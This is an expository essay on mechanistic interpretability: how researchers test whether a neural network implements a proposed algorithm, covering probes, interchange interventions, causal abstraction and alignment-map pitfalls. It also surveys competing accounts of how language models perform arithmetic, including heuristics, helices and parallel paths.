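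McCracken and colleagues' choice can also be defended. Bechtel and Shagrir put the edge detector's formula at the computational level, even though other methods also find edges. A group of units within a network has a narrower task than the whole network. The units with frequency k have to supply something close to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) for every answer c. The Clock and the Pizza are two ways of doing this, and the remainder account explains why it is useful. The remainder account is at the computational level for that group of units, but it describes part of the method for the whole network.

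The division between the levels thus depends on which task the explanation is about. Whether two networks share an algorithm also depends on how finely we describe the steps. The Clock and the Pizza are the same procedure if we describe both as intersecting approximate cosets, but they are different if we describe how they combine the angles of a and b. Only this second, finer description predicts that the Pizza will be least certain when its two inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle.

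## Testing whether a network uses a proposed algorithm

The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answer to every sum, so researchers could tell them apart only by interpreting the networks' internals. This is risky because researchers who interpret loosely enough can find almost any computation in almost any object.

### A kettle that squares numbers

Suppose a kettle holds one, two or three cups of water. If the cold kettle with n cups stands for the number n, and the hot kettle with n cups stands for n², then boiling the water squares the number. If the hot kettle stands for 2n instead, the same process doubles it.

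Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, states the condition that the kettle meets. A mechanism computes a function F if

I(P(c)) = F(I(c))

Here c is a physical state, P(c) is the state that follows it, and I is the interpretation, which assigns a content to each state. For three cups, both sides equal 9. Morton notes that without restrictions on I and P, every physical system computes every function. Putnam and Searle used such triviality arguments against simple theories of what it takes for a physical system to compute, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

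Morton requires a theory to give the same physical state the same content every time. Otherwise a theory of vision could explain perfect success by reinterpreting each state to fit whatever was in front of the eyes. But the kettle meets this requirement too. The philosopher David Chalmers also required the system to have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the matching way. For example, a program that squares 3 by adding 3 + 3 + 3 keeps a running total, and changing that total from 6 to 7 before the last step would change the answer from 9 to 10. The kettle doesn't meet Chalmers's requirement because no part of it corresponds to the running total.

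### Two clocks with the same face

People also infer too much from matching behaviour. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) criticise a common argument about networks as models of the brain, which holds that if a network's responses correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the network does what people do. They accept only the converse, that if a network did what people do, its responses would correlate with theirs. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

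They illustrate this with two clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Someone who studied the microchip would not learn how the clockwork turns the hands.

Guest and Martin add that researchers apply the argument in only one direction. When a network misclassifies a panda as a gibbon, researchers rarely conclude that it works differently from people, and tend instead to suggest changing its training or design.

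The same fallacy can occur in claims about algorithms, because column-by-column addition, counting and lookup all give the right sums. Matching outputs can still be good evidence if rival mechanisms would have produced different ones, and Guest and Martin agree that a model has to fit the data. Intervening on a mechanism can also distinguish it from others with the same outputs, just as taking out the battery stops only one of the two clocks.

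### What a probe shows

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a variable off a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear:

v ≈ w · h + c

Here h is the list of activations and v is the variable. The researchers fit w and c on some inputs and test them on others. If the probe predicts v well on the test inputs, the activations carry information about v in a form that a model this simple can extract, but the network may not use that information.

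For example, a toy network could add three numbers, a, b and c, with three units:

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = c, h₃ = a

output = h₁ + h₂ + 0 · h₃

A probe can recover the value of *a* from h₃ without error, but setting h₃ to 1,000 would not change the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a network of this kind to argue that probes cannot directly measure what an internal state does.

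Unused information is probably common in real networks. A network receives its whole input at the start, and later layers need not discard the parts that don't matter for the task. A language model might also keep information for a different purpose, such as whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, which helps it choose between "he" and "she" later but not between "is" and "are".

### Swapping a state between two runs

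Changing a state shows whether a network uses it, but an arbitrary value such as 1,000 may put the network in a condition that never normally occurs. An interchange intervention avoids extreme values by taking the new value from another run. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the state being tested. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, and replaces its state with the saved one.

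Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes a + b, stores the result somewhere, and then adds c. On (1, 2, 3) the network normally outputs 6. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the state thought to store a + b with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6) should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 rules out some alternatives, but a single swap is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two of them adds 6. A source of (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

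| What the swapped state stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1/n) · Σᵢ [N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = A(bᵢ, sᵢ)]

N(bᵢ, sᵢ) is the network's output on base bᵢ after the swap from source sᵢ, and A(bᵢ, sᵢ) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if not. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. For larger tasks, researchers have to test only a sample of the pairs.

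*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares candidates on the same task. It trains GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and measures this accuracy in each layer for each of the three partial sums.

### Causal abstraction

A perfect score on every possible intervention would make the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard define the relation by the equation

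τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω turns i into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation holds when intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of units.

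Trained networks rarely keep variables apart so neatly. Suppose the network that adds three numbers has two units,

p = 2(a + b) + c and q = (a + b) + 2c

and outputs (p + q)/3. Neither unit stores a + b. On (1, 2, 3) both equal 9, and on (4, 6, 9) they equal 29 and 28. Swapping p alone gives an output of about 12.7 and swapping q alone gives about 12.3, where the algorithm gives 13. But a researcher can first convert the activations into new coordinates, (2p − q)/3 and (2q − p)/3, which are a + b and c. The base becomes (3, 3) and the source (10, 9). Swapping the first coordinate gives (10, 3), and converting back gives p = 23 and q = 16. The output is now exactly 13.

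The conversion is called an alignment map. Researchers don't normally know the right map in advance, so they train one. In distributed alignment search, the network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the map until swaps in the new coordinates produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs they didn't use in training.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied interchange interventions, without trained maps, to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related, such as one about what every baker eats and another about what no angry baker eats. They proposed an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results in a tree. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, answered 88% of new cases correctly, and its responses to swaps partly matched the tree. An LSTM answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.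 The swap results are better evidence about strategy than the accuracy figures alone, but because the match was partial, the tree describes only some of what the BERT network does.

### A network with 45,702 explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation can pass tests like these. They trained a network with two layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations.

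They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly, then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps. There were 536 consistent readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. Starting from algorithms instead, they took only two candidates and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

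Larger networks made the problem worse. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

The larger totals come from the weaker test, which examines circuits in isolation. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be the part that computes it in the complete network, just as a hospital's backup generator could power the building but normally doesn't. The 159 matches are stronger evidence because those tests left the rest of the network running. However, some of them are the same algorithm mapped to different units, which may not matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm.

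XOR also limits what the tests can rule out. Not counting noise, it has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs to swap between, and each output is either 0 or 1. Adding three numbers allows a million pairs and 28 possible outputs, which should rule out many more rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this idea, because the number of explanations fell as they trained networks to compute more logical functions at once, up to four. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

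*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies a related gap in the theory. Even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not establish where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network. Locating the variables requires a further condition, such as a separate set of units or coordinates for each one.

### Maps that do the calculating

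In the example with p and q, the alignment map only separated two quantities that the network had mixed together. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if alignment maps can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof's other main assumptions are that the network is large enough for the algorithm, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that every layer can still lead to any output.

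The rough reason is that a swap combines coordinates from two inputs, and this combination need not occur in any ordinary run. When it doesn't, the network's normal behaviour places no limit on which activations the map should turn it into. If the algorithm predicts 12, the map can turn it into activations that make the rest of the network output 12, so the map supplies the answer, as the interpretation did for the kettle.

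Such maps might have existed only in theory, so the researchers tried to train some. In one task, a small network received four items and had to say whether the first pair and the last pair were of the same kind, either both alike or both different. The proposed algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. Linear maps matched this algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggested that the separate comparisons were no longer available there. Nonlinear maps were close to perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

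The other task used several of the Pythia language models. A sentence introduces two people, such as Ana and Ben, and ends with "Ben gave the key to". The model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained models, which could not do the task.

The theorem doesn't cover these untrained networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task. An algorithm that gives right answers can't be a causal abstraction of a network that gives wrong ones, and checking the ordinary outputs would have shown this immediately. The experiments still undermine the accuracy score, because it was perfect even for these networks. The knowledge of whom Ben gave the key to came from the map, which was trained to match the algorithm's answers, since random weights alone couldn't have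 supplied it.

For the task with four items, Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first item and computes everything else in one step. In practice, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the nonlinear map's limited capacity.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and mix activations but cannot look up answers. We can reasonably expect linear maps to find what a network uses, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input and can easily use anything that a weighted sum can extract. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate from the start.

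However, networks don't have to store variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encode a symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so no linear map can separate the two. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a variable with a causal role nonlinearly. But most researchers had only looked for variables stored linearly, so this is weak evidence that such models don't store any nonlinearly.

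Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra unit that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections. Suppose g is the unit's value, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and n is the quantity that controls the verb. The model uses "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1 throughout.

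| | (g, n) | New coordinates (g, n − g) |
|---|---|---|
| "The man" | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| "The woman" | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| "The man" after the swap | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The swap replaces the man's first coordinate with the woman's. Converting back to g and n then makes n equal to 1, so the model writes "the man are". By this test, the model seems to use the subject's sex to choose the verb, even though the unit that records sex was built to affect nothing. The map has linked a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one for the same nonsensical rule in a real Pythia model, which has no such added unit.

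Nobody would propose that rule, since the model's ordinary sentences contradict it. Addition in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is a more worrying case because the proposed algorithm is plausible. Adding 27 and 64 column by column means carrying 1 to the tens column. If the model stores "carry" as a variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotating the activations had not revealed such a variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a linear map on just two dimensions and found a variable that produced the predicted changes.

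They then removed those two dimensions from the model. Its accuracy at adding two-digit numbers fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of dimensions made almost no difference either. They could also use the same information about carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do. This is strong evidence that the model does not rely on the variable they had found, though models can sometimes make up for a missing part. Llama could still store the carry somewhere else.

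Tighter limits on the maps might help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps that never make a vector longer. The map in the table fails this condition because converting back turns (1, 0), which has length 1, into (1, 1), which has length about 1.4. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasite features are also possible, under stricter conditions, with pure rotations, which leave all lengths unchanged.

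### Preferring simple explanations

Another remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes. The Pythia results give some reason to do so, since an untrained model needed a complex map to reach a perfect score, while a map with one or two layers was enough later in training. The complexity of the map therefore gives some indication of how much of the computation the network does itself. Researchers could report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy, alongside the result for an untrained copy of the network.

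Researchers haven't agreed on how to trade simplicity against accuracy, though. They argued over the same trade-off for probes without settling it, because a complex probe can memorise answers that the activations don't make readily available. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

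Simplicity also failed to pick out a single explanation in the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues question why a completely different explanation should be rejected because it involves one more unit. Training rewards low loss, so a network with spare units need not use the simplest method. It may use a roundabout method or several methods at once.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting more than one explanation of a network. Physicists do this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different things but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for someone who only needs to predict or control a network on familiar inputs, but less so when the explanations disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

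### Trying new inputs

Such disagreements suggest that a better test is to try a map on inputs that differ from those it was trained on. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. A map that had found where the model stores the order of names should have worked for the new names too, provided that the model itself could handle them.

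Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply to the theorem on this point. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets someone control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation to cover inputs they have not yet tried. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. If the explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to manage with arrows too. The three also cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which linear maps of this kind helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task.

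Their concession seems harmless as long as "implements" is used in such a weak sense. It would mislead someone reading a report to decide whether to trust a system, because they would take the word to mean that the network follows the algorithm when nobody is intervening.

Testing on new inputs only partly solves the problem. The maps in the main experiments generalised to pairs they had not been trained on, so the new inputs have to be ones on which rival explanations disagree, as in the experiments with conflicting cues. A parasite feature can also generalise. In the table above, the false rule would pass for every new noun whose sex the extra unit records correctly. Removing the state exposes the false rule, as does checking whether the verb ever depends on the subject's sex in ordinary sentences. These checks test whether the network relies on the variable in normal operation, which a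 successful swap cannot establish.

### The microprocessor

Nobody knows the right answer for a language model, so the result of such a test can't be checked against it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a system whose workings were already known, the 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analyzed it with methods from neuroscience.

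They disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Somewhat under half of the transistors made no difference, and a similar number stopped all three games from starting. The rest stopped only one or two. The transistors are parts of general components, such as circuits for adding, and a game can depend on a transistor that the others don't need, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The activity of some transistors also followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no special role in producing brightness. Other methods also found patterns in the data, but none revealed how the chip is organised.

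Interchange interventions, guided by a hypothesis about the task, would avoid some of these mistakes. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of transistors stores the second number in a sum. While the chip computes 2 + 5, the researcher can replace the group's state with its state from a run computing 2 + 9. If the hypothesis is right, the result should change from 7 to 11. This swap tests what the group stores, whereas disabling the group would only show that the addition depends on it. Similarly, if swapping a supposed brightness transistor's state between bright and dark pixels left the screen unchanged, that would be evidence against its supposed role.

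But someone has to think of addition before they can test for it. The hypothesis that a transistor is for Donkey Kong would fail a swap test, but the result would not point to an adder. Studying the chip through games was part of the problem, because playing Donkey Kong is a program's task, while the chip's task is to carry out simple instructions, whatever the program. Someone who studies a language model only through whole tasks, such as answering medical questions, could make the same mistake about its parts. Complete access to the transistors was not enough to describe the chip's task correctly, and the same is true of a network's weights.

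Jonas and Kording also recommended testing methods on systems that people already understand. Trained alignment maps make this advice more important, because they can produce a convincing match to an algorithm that the system doesn't use. A researcher could run distributed alignment search on the chip's states with several algorithms that the chip's designers know to be wrong, and count how many pass.

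## Behaviour that no single compact strategy explains

When a language model is asked for 226 − 68, the task is clear because the answer is undisputed. Several groups have looked for the method that models use to answer such problems without writing out any working, and they have described it in quite different ways.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were as short as "226 − 68 =" and used numbers from 0 to 300, each a single token. To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

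In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. When researchers replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the correct answer kept 96% of its score, on a scale where 0 is the score with every component averaged out. Within those feed-forward layers, 200 units per layer (about 1.5%) were enough.

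Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result contains a certain digit, when one of the inputs leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the two inputs are equal. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

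Three invented rules show how such units can single out an answer together. Each rule adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Rule active for 226 − 68 | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers automatically classified a unit as following a rule if at least 60% of the sums that affected it most fitted that rule. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important units in Llama 3 8B followed at least one rule. Accuracy started at 95%, and switching off all the units for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums the rule applied to, usually with less effect on other sums. Accuracy didn't collapse, partly because several rules contribute to each answer. Switching off units from many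 of the rules that applied to a sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units from other rules.

The account explains the model's errors less well. The sums the model got wrong had more applicable units on average than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that it fails when too few rules apply. The units' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly smaller for the incorrectly answered sums, but the difference is too small to predict with confidence which sums the model will get wrong.

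### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a simpler conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the vector for a number *a* is close to

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

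where C is a fitted matrix. With a single period T, this formula describes a helix, a curve that goes round in circles while also moving forwards. The circle with a period of 10 records the last digit, and the one with a period of 2 records whether the number is even.

One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaced the model's state for the first number in a sum with the helix's approximation of the state for a different number. It measured how much this raised the score of the answer that was correct with the new number. At the best layer for each method, the real state for the new number raised the score by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

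Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models combine these helices with the Clock, the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a network trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 seem to build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The researchers also fitted waves to the inputs of the 4,587 most important units, about 1% of the total. Replacing those inputs with the fitted values preserved roughly 75% of the performance the units gave with their real inputs.

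Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, the calculation that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. The Pizza algorithm, or some other method, might produce the same helix, so the experiments are better evidence for their claim about how the models represent numbers than for their claim about how the models add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use, particularly in Llama 3.1, where the helix for a + b had less effect.

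### Rough size and last digit

In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59, and found paths that work in parallel. One estimates the sum roughly, while another works out the last digit precisely from the 6 and the 9. If the rough estimate is from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5. The model never has to carry a 1.

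When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add by having to produce the right numbers. Its description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about its strategy. Anthropic also warned that its tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts.

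Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) adds that a model can use one mechanism for several tasks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found a group of units in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers and works out dates. To find the month sixteen months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 16 to get 24, and converts the result to December. The units solve several small problems in parallel: for 6 + 8, some calculate that the answer is even, others that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and others that it ends in 4.

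Goodfire changed which month the model named by moving the sum's position on these circles. However, this required making the circles many times larger than normal, so Goodfire calls its account incomplete.

All of these models came out between 2021 and 2024. Current models are far more capable and can write out their working or run a program, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them.

### Whether the accounts conflict

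| Account | Models | Method | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Replacing activations, sorting units by rule, switching units off | 91% of the most important units in Llama 3 8B |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Fitting waves and substituting them for activations | About 75% of the performance of selected units in GPT-J |
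| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tracing how internal features affect one another | A fraction of the computation |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | Tracing information and moving sums round the circles | One group of units, used in several tasks |

A unit can fit a rule at the 60% threshold and still often respond to the wrong sums. The 75% measures the network's performance, not the share of units the formula fits.

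Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same units in different ways. If a unit's activation is a wave in a + b with a period of 10, it is most active for answers with a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it under a rule such as "the result ends in 4". A unit with a period of 100 is highly active over a long run of neighbouring answers, so it would look like a rule about a range. Similarly, one of Anthropic's two paths gives the last digit, as short periods do, and the other gives the rough size, as longer periods do.

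The accounts differ on how closely the rules are related. If the Clock is right, the rules are parts of a few waves, so finding a unit for answers ending in 4 gives some reason to expect one for answers ending in 5, which it would not if the rules were unrelated. Goodfire's result supports a shared structure, at least in one layer. But four periods are not enough for all arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found a unit that responds to subtractions whose result is divisible by 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on three other tasks: integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. The models seem to use the same representation of numbers in many calculations and add more specialised rules to it.

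### A separate response for each region

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) explains why a network might end up with so many rules. He calls a step in a computation content-specific if it gives appropriate results only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. For example, an image classifier goes from certain patterns of pixels to "train" and from others to "cherry". We can learn almost nothing about which patterns should lead to "cherry" from the ones that should lead to "train".

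By comparison, the inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" uses a procedure that still works if we replace sparrows with robins. Shea calls such a computation non-content-specific, because what makes the procedure right doesn't depend on the particular things it is about.

After training, content-specific computation gives an answer quickly, without searching through possibilities. But training requires a great many examples, and learning a new response can disrupt old ones because the same weights produce them all.

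Shea's claim is about patterns of activation across a layer. The individual units all do the same kind of arithmetic, whatever the input represents. He also leaves open, as an empirical question, which steps in a given network are content-specific. Networks can learn general procedures, and some parts of transformers seem to have fairly general functions, such as attending to the object of a sentence. A content-specific network is also more than a lookup table, since later layers can use the result of an early step many times.

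The distinction matters for explanation because a common principle lets one statement cover many cases. "Add the two numbers" covers all 10,000 of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums. But when a system has learned that dogs bark, cats miow and ducks quack, a description of its strategy can't be much shorter than the list of animals and their sounds. "Give each animal its usual sound" is short, but it leaves out the list of sounds, which is what the system had to learn.

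Most of the addition rules fall between these extremes. A unit for results between 150 and 180 treats thousands of sums alike, but it doesn't help with a sum whose answer is 400.

### Cognition without a higher-level explanation

The psychologist James McClelland and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion in *Letting Structure Emerge* (2010). They argued that thought and language arise from the interactions of many simple processes, none of which is a thought or a rule. On their view, rules and categories are abstractions that are sometimes useful but often misleading, because nothing in the underlying processes corresponds to them. If they are right, some cognition may have no accurate functional explanation above the level of the network. An accurate explanation would describe the network's units, their connections and how the network learned.

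The English past tense is a standard example in this tradition. "Kept", "slept" and "wept" break the rule of adding "-ed", but they resemble one another and still end in a sound like the regular ending. A rule with a separate list of exceptions does not capture these similarities. A network that learns many verbs with the same weights can learn the similarities without storing a rule or a list.

This is a good argument against assuming that a network contains the rules in a grammar book, but it doesn't rule out other higher-level descriptions. The schoolbook method of addition doesn't describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds either, but researchers found that the model uses rough sizes, last digits and circles instead. Somebody who had tried only the schoolbook method might have concluded too early that no higher-level description could explain the model's sums.

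Freeborn (2026) takes a position between the two in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. The paper's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep networks often track real regularities, but in fragments that are only weakly unified. The networks' internal variables tend not to match the natural variables of the subject, and each fragment may be reliable only for some inputs.

Freeborn explains weak unification with an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part doesn't support the others. A list of capital cities is monstrous in this sense, because learning the capital of France doesn't help with the capital of Peru. A network that has memorised sums is similar. But once it has learned a general method for modular addition, success on some sums is evidence that it will succeed on the rest.

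In one of Freeborn's examples, a system learns the position of Mars in the sky from Tycho Brahe's observations. One version fits the planet's longitude and latitude directly as functions of the date. It captures real patterns in the planet's movement but doesn't give the shape of the orbit. Another version, with an elliptical orbit built into its design, estimates an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern value of about 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that the second version's unity came largely from its designer.

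Training puts little pressure on networks to unify what they learn. Small changes to the weights tend to produce methods that work for some cases before producing one that works for all. Once the loss is low, these separate methods can remain unless something like weight decay pushes the network towards a simpler solution.

Freeborn offers arithmetic in language models as a possible example, citing Nikankin and colleagues. Goodfire's result complicates this, because using the same units for numbers, weekdays and months is a kind of unification. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is only about what networks often do. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to agree on a measure of fragmentation and apply it to many networks and tasks.

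### How long the description becomes

One could reply that a symbolic description can still be a good approximation, as Griffiths and colleagues argue for rules of grammar and logic. A collection of heuristics could also be called a strategy, since it too consists of regularities and steps. Freeborn describes a similar debate, in which Prasetya argued that networks are hard to explain because each needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that an account can unify less than Newton's mechanics does and still explain.

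Both replies are right as far as they go, but they would also let a complete list of answers count as a strategy. Description length offers a way to tell the difference. Freeborn uses a standard formula from information theory:

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from it. Lengths are in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. The hypothesis compresses the data only if L(H) + L(D | H) is less than the length of the data alone.

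We can apply this roughly to Llama 3 8B. There are 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, with 601 possible answers, and picking out one answer takes about 9.2 bits. The model gets 97% of the sums right. Assume that each heuristic takes 25 bits to describe, including how strongly it counts. (That figure is invented.)

| Description of the model's answers | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
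| A list of every answer | 836,000 |
| "It adds", with a list of its errors | 43,000 |
| 3,200 heuristics | 80,000, plus a list of the answers they fail to predict |

The heuristics are much shorter than the full list, so they do capture real regularities. But the symbolic description, "it adds" plus a list of every error, is shorter still, which makes it the better summary of what this model answers.

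GPT-J, by contrast, got only 23% of the additions right in the same study. Describing its behaviour as "it adds" and listing the errors would take about 675,000 bits, compared with about 788,000 for listing every answer. A set of heuristics could be a far shorter description, but only if it also predicted most of the wrong answers, and there is little evidence that it can.

The trigonometric account is short only in outline. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled 4,587 units in GPT-J by fitting 27 numbers to each, or about 124,000 numbers in all. A table of the 10,000 answers would contain far fewer, but it wouldn't describe the inside of the network as the fitted numbers do. A compact account of an algorithm can become very long when it also has to describe how a particular network carries the algorithm out.

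### What a description predicts

A longer description can be worth having if it allows correct predictions that a shorter one doesn't. A researcher who knows the heuristics can correctly predict that switching off the units for results between 150 and 180 will do more damage to subtractions with results in that range than to others, but couldn't predict this from "it adds".

These explanations of addition are less useful for larger numbers. Llama 3 has no single token for numbers above 999, so it has to combine several tokens, and a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't explain how. "It adds" predicts correct answers for numbers of any size, but Freeborn cites evidence that language models fail more often as numbers grow. The waves seem more promising because every whole number has a place on a circle with a period of 10, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents three-digit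 numbers differently from smaller ones, so a helix fitted to numbers below 100 can't simply be extended.

A fairer test would be to fit each description to half of a model's answers and use it to predict the other half, including the mistakes. If the heuristics predicted the mistakes much better than "it adds" with a general error rate, their extra length would be justified.

Predictions can also show whether fragments belong together. If Llama 3.1 uses the same units for numbers and months, damaging those units so that it fails at 8 + 6 should often also make it fail to name the month six months after August. A list of separate rules for numbers and months would give no reason to expect this.

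## Features of a network that its task does not explain

Two networks can do the same task perfectly and still differ in their internal organisation and in how they respond to inputs outside the task. The task determines which responses are correct, and both networks give those responses, so the task cannot by itself explain these differences.

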